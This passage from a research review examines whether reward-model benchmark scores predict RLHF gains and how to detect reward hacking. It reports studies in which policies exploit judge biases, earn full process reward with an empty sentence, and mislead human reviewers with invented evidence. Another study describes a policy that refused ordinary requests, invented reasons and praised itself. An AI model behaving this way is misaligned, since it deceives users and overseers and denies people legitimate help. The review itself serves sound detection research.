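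The team trained four small language models with RLOO against 13 reward models each, repeated every run three times, and used ArmoRM as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing the reward model that scored highest on it usually gave a gain closer to the best available. Weighting answers by their probability didn't help consistently. Harm-aware accuracy's advantage held with another prompt dataset, another model as the true reward, and a GPT model as the judge.

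The correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative, even though the team measured accuracy on the same prompts it used for training. A mismatch between benchmark and training prompts therefore can't explain the weak correlations. Part of the reason may be that the answers came from the dataset rather than the policy. Accuracy measured this way also leaves out reward variance and can't detect errors on kinds of answers that the policy starts to write only later in training.

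### A less accurate judge that trained a better policy

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares reward models with a judge that grades answers against a list of requirements. For each of 130,000 instructions, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct read several answers of varying quality and wrote a checklist of ways to fail. The same model then graded two new answers 25 times on every item, and the team averaged the grades. Where a program could check an item, such as whether a word appears, its result counted too. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO on the resulting preferences and, separately, on preferences from each of two specialised reward models.

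| | Before training | Checklist | Skywork 27B | ArmoRM 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Judge's accuracy on RewardBench* | | | | |
| Hard chat | | 80.7 | 89.9 | 76.8 |
| Reasoning | | 88.5 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| Safety | | 71.4 | 93.0 | 90.5 |
| *Policy's score* | | | | |
| IFEval | 77.3 | 78.6 | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 84.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 |
| FollowBench, all constraints met | 71.4 | 75.3 | 69.5 | 70.4 |
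| ArenaHard | 51.3 | 54.6 | 55.1 | 50.8 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 36.2 | 44.8 | 37.6 |

The checklist judge was about ten points less accurate than Skywork on hard chat and on reasoning, and over 20 points less accurate on safety. But the policy trained against it was the only one to improve on all five benchmarks, and it scored highest on the three that test detailed instructions. Both specialised reward models made the policy worse on IFEval and FollowBench. Skywork's policy did better on the two benchmarks of general requests, and still led on AlpacaEval after correcting for length (41.5 against 37.1).

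Comparing the subjects tested helps explain the mismatch. The checklist judge was furthest behind in safety, which none of the five policy benchmarks is designed to test. Its checklists covered whether an answer did what the user had asked, which three of those benchmarks measure. The training pairs also differed. For the checklist, the team kept the 40% of pairs with the largest difference on any single item, and for the reward models, the 40% with the largest difference in overall score. Part of the checklist's advantage may therefore come from clearer training pairs.

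The checklists themselves mattered, since the same 72-billion-parameter judge produced a worse policy without them. That policy scored 75.2 on IFEval and 76.1 on InFoBench, both below the starting model's scores. Grading took about four days on eight H100 chips.

### What a gap between domains forecasts

Few of these studies compare accuracy in a subject with the policy's improvement in that subject. Wen and colleagues did so for RewardBench's categories. The table gives the rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy in a category and the share of the possible improvement that its policy achieved in that category.

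| Category | Best-of-*n* | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Hard chat | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Code | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Maths | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| Safety | 0.69 | 0.53 |

Maths accuracy predicted the maths result much better than accuracy in any other category with best-of-*n*, but it predicted almost nothing with PPO, where safety accuracy was a slightly better predictor, at 0.31. Wen and colleagues suggest that different types of prompts influence one another during PPO. Best-of-*n* doesn't change the policy's weights, so a chat prompt can't affect a maths answer. The formatting flaw in RewardBench's maths pairs, described earlier, can't explain the difference between the two methods, because both sets of results use the same accuracy figures. The gold model was itself a reward model, however, so the maths results measure improvement in gold score, not in the number of correct solutions.

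Frick and colleagues' results suggest that science may be even harder to forecast. They measured how often nine reward models picked the correct answer from pairs written by the same language model, which resembles the task in training. Accuracy ranged from 63% to 79% on MATH, but only from 53% to 59% on GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions. In the published figures, the correlation with the trained policy's Arena score is about 0.75 for MATH and 0.15 for GPQA. All the reward models were so close to chance on GPQA that their scores barely differed. The Arena score also covers all kinds of requests, so these correlations don't show whether the policies became better at maths or science.

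The same study gives some reason to pay attention to a reward model's weakest subject. When the team put the categories on a common scale and judged each reward model by its lower scores instead of its average, the correlation with the votes rose for nearly every metric, reaching 0.80 for accuracy. LMArena's explanation is that a policy can exploit a weakness in any domain during training. This fits what is known about exploitable errors, but nine reward models are too few to establish it, and the experiment didn't check the policies' answers for exploitation.

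Accuracy is therefore most useful for ruling reward models out. The weakest reward models in Malik and colleagues' PPO runs produced worse policies. High variance doesn't make up for low accuracy. Among the four public reward models in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, training against the one with the highest variance raised that model's own score most, but the model was inaccurate and the true reward didn't rise to match. If a reward model is near 50% accuracy on physics pairs, a developer has good reason not to use it to select physics answers, and little reason to expect reinforcement learning to extract a better signal from it.

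Among reward models that pass such a screen, accuracy rankings are a poor basis for choosing one for reinforcement learning. If a reward model is 20 points more accurate on chat than on physics, best-of-*n* will probably help chat more. But that doesn't predict a similar gap after PPO or GRPO, because the gain in physics also depends on how much room the policy has to improve, how much the scores of its own physics answers vary, and what it learns from the other prompts. Malik and colleagues recommend that developers use a high-scoring reward model's training recipe in their own setup instead of downloading the model at the top of the leaderboard.

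## Telling a real quality gain from exploitation of the reward model

A reward model's scores rise both when a policy's answers improve and when the policy learns to exploit the reward model, so telling the two apart requires evidence from outside the reward model. The table lists the usual tests from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What a good result rules out | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
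| The reward model's own score | Training failed to raise the score | Anything the reward model misjudges |
| A second reward model | Exploitation of quirks peculiar to the first | Biases that both models share |
| A language model from another family as judge | Many errors specific to the reward model | Biases common to language models, or answers that manipulate the judge |
| The same comparison, corrected for length and style | Length and formatting explain the whole gain | Other persuasive features |
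| Expert human review | Faults an expert can find in the time allowed | Faults that take longer to find |
| Checked correctness on new problems | Wrong final answers that look right | Faulty reasoning behind a right answer, or a poor explanation |

The strongest test is to check whether the policy's answers are correct, but this works only on prompts whose answers can be verified. A bad result is usually more informative than a good one. For example, if the score from the reward model used in training rises while a second reward model's score falls, something is probably wrong, but both scores can also rise because the policy is exploiting a flaw the two models share.

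Developers should report each test by domain and by checkpoint, since an average can hide a decline in a weak domain and a final result can hide an earlier peak. *Rubric Dropout* uses a workable schedule. Every 20 training steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the policy's answers to prompts unlike those used in training. It tracks the stronger judge's score, the gap between the two scores, and the share of criteria that only the training judge marks as satisfied. It also tracks the reward on familiar prompts, because an intended fix that only slows training would narrow the gap too.

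Checkpoint spacing matters because exploitation can start at very different times. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added known biases to a judge to see when a policy began to exploit them. Gupta and Joshi report that policies exploited six of the eight biases, after 68 to 478 steps.

### Rescoring edited answers

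A developer can learn more from the training score by editing the policy's answers and scoring them again. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reward Under Attack* with process reward models, which score each step of a solution. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy with GRPO on AIME 2024 problems, using a process reward model as the only source of reward. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy peaked at 3 to 4%.

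The team then rephrased the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward was 0.246 for the untrained policy's solutions, 0.641 for the trained policy's, and 0.472 for the rephrased versions. Rephrasing removed 43% of the gain (0.169 of 0.395).

The remaining 57% isn't necessarily a real improvement. Accuracy on the training problems stayed close to zero, so the policy may only have learned to write more elaborate wrong mathematics. The comparison also lacks rephrased solutions from the untrained policy, which would show how much rephrasing lowers scores in general. That effect is probably small, since rephrasing ordinary solutions changed the scores of a larger Skywork model by only 0.02 on average.

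A process reward model from Qwen failed differently. It scores a solution by its worst step, and the policy learned to write a single opening sentence with no mathematics in it. The reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, while accuracy fell to zero. Tiwari and colleagues had earlier run an automated search for token sequences that would raise the same model's scores. That search failed, so the model's resistance to it didn't predict resistance to ordinary training.

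### A second reward model, or a look inside the first

A second reward model helps only if it is reliable where the first one is weak. *HARVE* (2026) tests eight open reward models on pairs that contain a sound answer and one designed to exploit common weaknesses. The models preferred the sound answer at average rates of 67.5% to 84.1%, but every model did poorly in at least one category. When the bad answer had its hedges removed, one model preferred the sound answer in only 21.4% of pairs and another in 40.0%. Larger models weren't always more reliable, as a 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones in most categories. A developer should therefore compare the two models' scores on particular kinds of answer as well as on average.

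Exploitation may also be detectable in a reward model's internal representations. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) introduces InfoRM, a reward model that compresses each answer into a short vector before scoring it. The model is trained to keep information that predicts people's preferences in this vector and to discard other information about the answer.

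The team records the vectors of answers from the policy before reinforcement learning, and calculates their mean *μ* and covariance matrix Σ. A later answer with vector *s* then lies at a Mahalanobis distance of

$$D(s)=\sqrt{(s-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}$$

This distance accounts for how much the original answers vary in each direction, so even a small shift produces a large distance in a direction where they hardly vary. If the original vectors follow a normal distribution, *D*² follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the probability of a distance at least that large. The team flags answers for which this probability is below a threshold such as 1%. If the share of flagged answers climbs well above that threshold during training, the policy is writing unusual answers.

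Across four language models and 15 datasets, answers that exploited the reward model were clear outliers, while the trained policy's other answers stayed close to the original model's. This separation didn't appear inside standard reward models. But GPT-4 labeled answers as exploitative by looking for common patterns, so the result is little evidence about subtler exploitation that GPT-4 would miss.

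An outlier may be a good answer, since a much better derivation might also be unlike anything the original policy wrote. A confident mistake could look normal if the original policy often made it. When training mixes domains, a developer would also need a separate mean and covariance for each domain, or ordinary physics answers might look unusual compared with chat answers.

### A stronger judge and a badly specified rubric

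Grading answers against a rubric, or list of written criteria, can go wrong in two ways. The judge can credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or the rubric can leave out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated these problems in medicine and science. In each domain, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models from different companies, none used in training, graded the same answers against the same rubrics.

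To measure exploitation, the team looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last checkpoint, 25 steps earlier:

$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\sum w\,N\,U}{\sum w\,N}$$

*N* is 1 if the judge newly credits a criterion and 0 otherwise, *U* is 1 if all three panel members reject it and 0 otherwise, and *w* is its weight. If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%.

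| | Medicine, weak judge | Medicine, strong judge | Science, weak judge | Science, strong judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria wrongly credited before training | 10.3% | 4.8% | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Exploitation rate during training | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21% | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28% |
| Change in overall quality, judged without the rubric | −2.26 | −0.95 | −1.65 | −0.31 |

With the weak judges, the training reward kept rising after the panel's scores had levelled off. The exploitation rate could have risen partly because real gains were running out, since judging errors would then make up more of the new credits. But the medical policy trained with the weak judge also got worse on HealthBench, whose rubrics physicians wrote. Its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

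The weak judge was less accurate in science, where it wrongly credited almost twice as many criteria as in medicine, and the exploitation rate was also higher there. But overall quality, on a seven-point scale, fell more in medicine. This comparison is limited because each setting was run only once and the domains also differed in their prompts and rubrics.

The weak judge gave undeserved credit in about seven times as many cases as the stronger one, but both made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. In 36.0% of the wrongly credited cases, the answer met only part of the criterion. In 34.6%, the judge credited something the answer never stated, and in 29.4% it accepted a related but different point.

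Mahmoud and colleagues also found a cheaper warning sign, which they call the self-internalization gap. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the team calculates how much less probable those answers are without it:

$$\Delta=\text{mean}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi(y\mid x,\text{rubric})\big]$$

The logarithms are averages per token. As the policy learns to meet the criteria without being shown them, Δ rises towards zero. Within each run, Δ correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of that score's peak. Under the weak judges, the training reward did not show when to stop. But Δ depends on the rubric, so it can't reveal what the rubric leaves out.

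The rubrics left out a lot. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when following the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when judging without it. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight. The policy met 27.6% of these before training and 42.5% after. The share it met of the criteria that require accuracy or forbid something fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers also became longer and contained more false claims. These are correlations, and the team didn't test whether different weights would have prevented the decline. Still, a developer who evaluates a policy only with the criteria used in training can't detect this kind of failure, however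 good the judge is.

### Judges that share errors or fall for the same answers

Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 sentence pairs had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, they are worth

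$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above about 2.6. By the same formula, a panel of three would be worth about 1.7.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Nine independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on about 9% of pairs. Many of these pairs are ambiguous, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose. But on RewardBench's answer pairs, too, the nine judges were worth only about two independent votes. Kohli used fixed test items, whereas training can push a policy toward answers that several judges overrate.

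Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, show how serious this problem can be. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its scores. Policies trained against judges that gave a score directly showed the familiar overoptimisation curve. Policies trained against judges that reasoned first kept getting higher scores from the gold judge, which looked like a success.

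When the researchers read the answers, they found that one of these policies, based on Llama-3.1-8B, consistently refused ordinary requests, invented a reason for the refusal and praised its own response across the 100 examples they inspected. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to target this behavior, but the judge still favored these answers.

Using a judge from another model family didn't expose the exploitation either. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a newer version of ArenaHard, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. The policy scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, but another policy, trained against a judge that compared pairs of answers, used similar tricks to score 86.2% on them, about the same as OpenAI's o3.

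One sign of exploitation was that the gold judge's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. A sudden jump is a good reason to read a sample of answers from before and after it. The reasoning judges had also learned from the gold judge's written reasoning, and policies trained against reasoning judges that hadn't learned from it no longer exploited the gold judge. An evaluation judge is therefore less independent if the training judge learned from it.

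### Correcting for length and style

A common way to correct for style is to add it to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \succ B)=\sigma\big(\theta_A-\theta_B+\gamma\cdot(z_A-z_B)\big)$$

Here θ is each policy's strength, *z* is a list of an answer's style features, such as its length and number of headings, and γ measures how much those features sway the judge. Ranking policies by θ alone estimates which would win if their answers had the same style.

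If a policy's advantage disappears under style control, length or formatting probably explains it. Any advantage that remains has another cause, which may not be quality. The policy that matched o3 on hard prompts did so even with style control on, because style control doesn't correct for manipulative text. It can also remove real gains. Filling in a missing step makes a derivation both longer and better, and style control can't fully separate the two effects. Rewriting both answers in the same format, or comparing answers of similar length, is a useful second check.

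### When people are the judges

Human reviewers can be misled too. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on questions about long passages and on programming problems. Reviewers had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run on their own test cases. The team checked the reviewers' verdicts against reference answers and full sets of unit tests.

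One policy was trained to answer questions using a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. After training, the share of its answers that reviewers approved rose by 9.4 percentage points, although its accuracy had barely changed. Reviewers also accepted 70.2% of its wrong answers, up from 46.7%. The policy had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and subtly flawed arguments.

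On programming, approval rose by 14.3 points, again with little change in correctness. That policy was rewarded using two simple unit tests per problem, as a stand-in for the checks people tend to make, so the result doesn't show the effect of a learned reward model. All these models are now old and had 7 billion parameters. Reviewers with more time would probably have caught more errors. For STEM answers, it would help if reviewers solved the problem themselves before reading the policy's solution, and didn't know which policy wrote it.

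A similar weakness appeared on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

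OpenAI's offline evaluations and a trial with a small share of users had both looked good, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results. The trial was a poor check for sycophancy because it measured users' approval, which was also part of what the training rewarded. The testers' impressions were more independent of that reward, though less precise.

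### Checked correctness on new problems

A correctness check can reveal exploitation only if it differs from the one used in training. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 250 short Python problems with two sets of tests. The original tests, about three per problem, let some wrong programs pass. The replacement set has about 105 per problem. Zhang ran the training five times with each set, for 400 steps per run.

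The policy trained with the leaky tests earned 8.37 points more training reward than the one trained with the stricter tests. But when both were graded with the stricter tests on held-out problems, it scored 0.20 points lower, with a 90% interval from 0.74 points lower to 0.42 points higher. Both policies improved on the starting model by 2.3 to 2.9 points on held-out problems from the same collection. The extra training reward therefore came from more lenient grading rather than greater skill, though training with the leaky tests did no measurable damage.

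The policy had not learned to exploit the tests. The share of its rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests stayed at about 15% throughout training, and the untrained model already made the same kinds of mistake. Sampling 16 programs per problem before training predicted which problems would have wrong code rewarded, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Zhang audited all 2,821 of these supposedly wrong programs and found that only 47.6% were definitely wrong. Many of the rest had failed because of faults in the stricter tests. The results cover small models and short runs, so they don't show that leaky tests are safe in general.

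A gap between the training reward and checked correctness can have a harmless cause, such as a lenient scoring rule. The gap is more worrying if it grows during training, as it did under the weak medical judge.

Checking final answers doesn't show whether a policy has learned anything new, because training may only make it more consistent at problems it could already solve. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend reporting pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct, alongside pass@1. If only pass@1 rises, the policy has probably become more consistent, which is still useful to people who ask a question once.

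### Baselines with an uninformative reward

Even a real gain on a correctness test may depend little on the accuracy of the reward. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained with random rewards and 29.1 when trained with correct ones. A developer who tested only correct rewards might attribute all 29.1 points to them, but at most about 7.7 points depended on the rewards being correct.

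A format-reward baseline rewards any answer in the required format, such as a boxed result, whether or not the answer is right. If training on this reward produces most of the gain, the policy has mainly learned to present its answers in a way that the grader can read.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) supports contamination as the explanation, meaning that the model had already seen the test problems. On the paper's new set of randomly generated calculations, correct rewards steadily improved accuracy, while random and incorrect rewards left it roughly unchanged or produced small, unstable gains.

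*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that contamination isn't the whole explanation. Its training data aren't among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math, and Gupta and Joshi report that it found gains in other model families too. But the test problems could still be contaminated even if the training data are clean. Baselines are useful whichever explanation is right.

The baseline has to use the same prompts as the main run. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training an OLMo model with random rewards on meaningless token sequences. The results differed greatly depending on whether a maths instruction accompanied the tokens. The prompt can bring out useful behaviour, which some random updates then reinforce.

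One suitable baseline for a learned reward model would shuffle the scores among the answers to each prompt. If four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the shuffled run assigns those four numbers at random. Training then makes updates of similar size, but the scores contain no information about quality. A second baseline could reward length alone. If it matched the reward model's results on an LLM-judged benchmark, the reward model's apparent contribution there would be in doubt.

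### What would settle the HelpSteer3 case

The published evidence for the policy trained against NVIDIA's English reward model comes from tests in the middle of the table. Language models other than the reward model graded the policy's answers, so its gains are unlikely to come merely from exploiting that reward model's quirks. But the results don't include style-controlled scores, expert reviews or uninformative-reward baselines, and WildBench's "data analysis and maths" category doesn't test science. The evidence is therefore moderate for a general improvement and weak for a STEM improvement.

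For general prompts, the most useful addition would be blind human comparisons of the starting policy with several checkpoints, corrected for length and style. Reviewers should also check factual claims, because the medical policy's answers became more complete but less accurate.

STEM prompts need two measurements. The first is accuracy on new problems with known answers. If training switches 20% of the policy's answers from right to wrong or wrong to right, detecting a gain of 10 percentage points with 80% power would take about 150 questions, and detecting a gain of 3 points would take about 1,700. Sets like AIME are far too small for this. The second measurement covers explanations and other open-ended answers. Reviewers with a degree in the subject and enough time to check the working would count errors in each answer and choose between answers of similar length.

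The two measurements together would help explain a rising reward on STEM prompts:

| Accuracy on new problems | Experts' preference at similar length | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | A real improvement in both solving and explaining |
| Unchanged | Rises | Better explanations, with no gain in problem-solving |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Mostly longer or better-formatted answers |
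| Falls | Rises | More persuasive answers that are more often wrong |
| Falls | Falls | Exploitation, or damage from training on other domains |

Two more training runs would help identify the cause. One, with shuffled scores, would show how much of any gain depends on the reward model's judgements. The other, without the STEM prompts, would show whether a change in STEM performance comes from the scores on those prompts or from updates in other domains.
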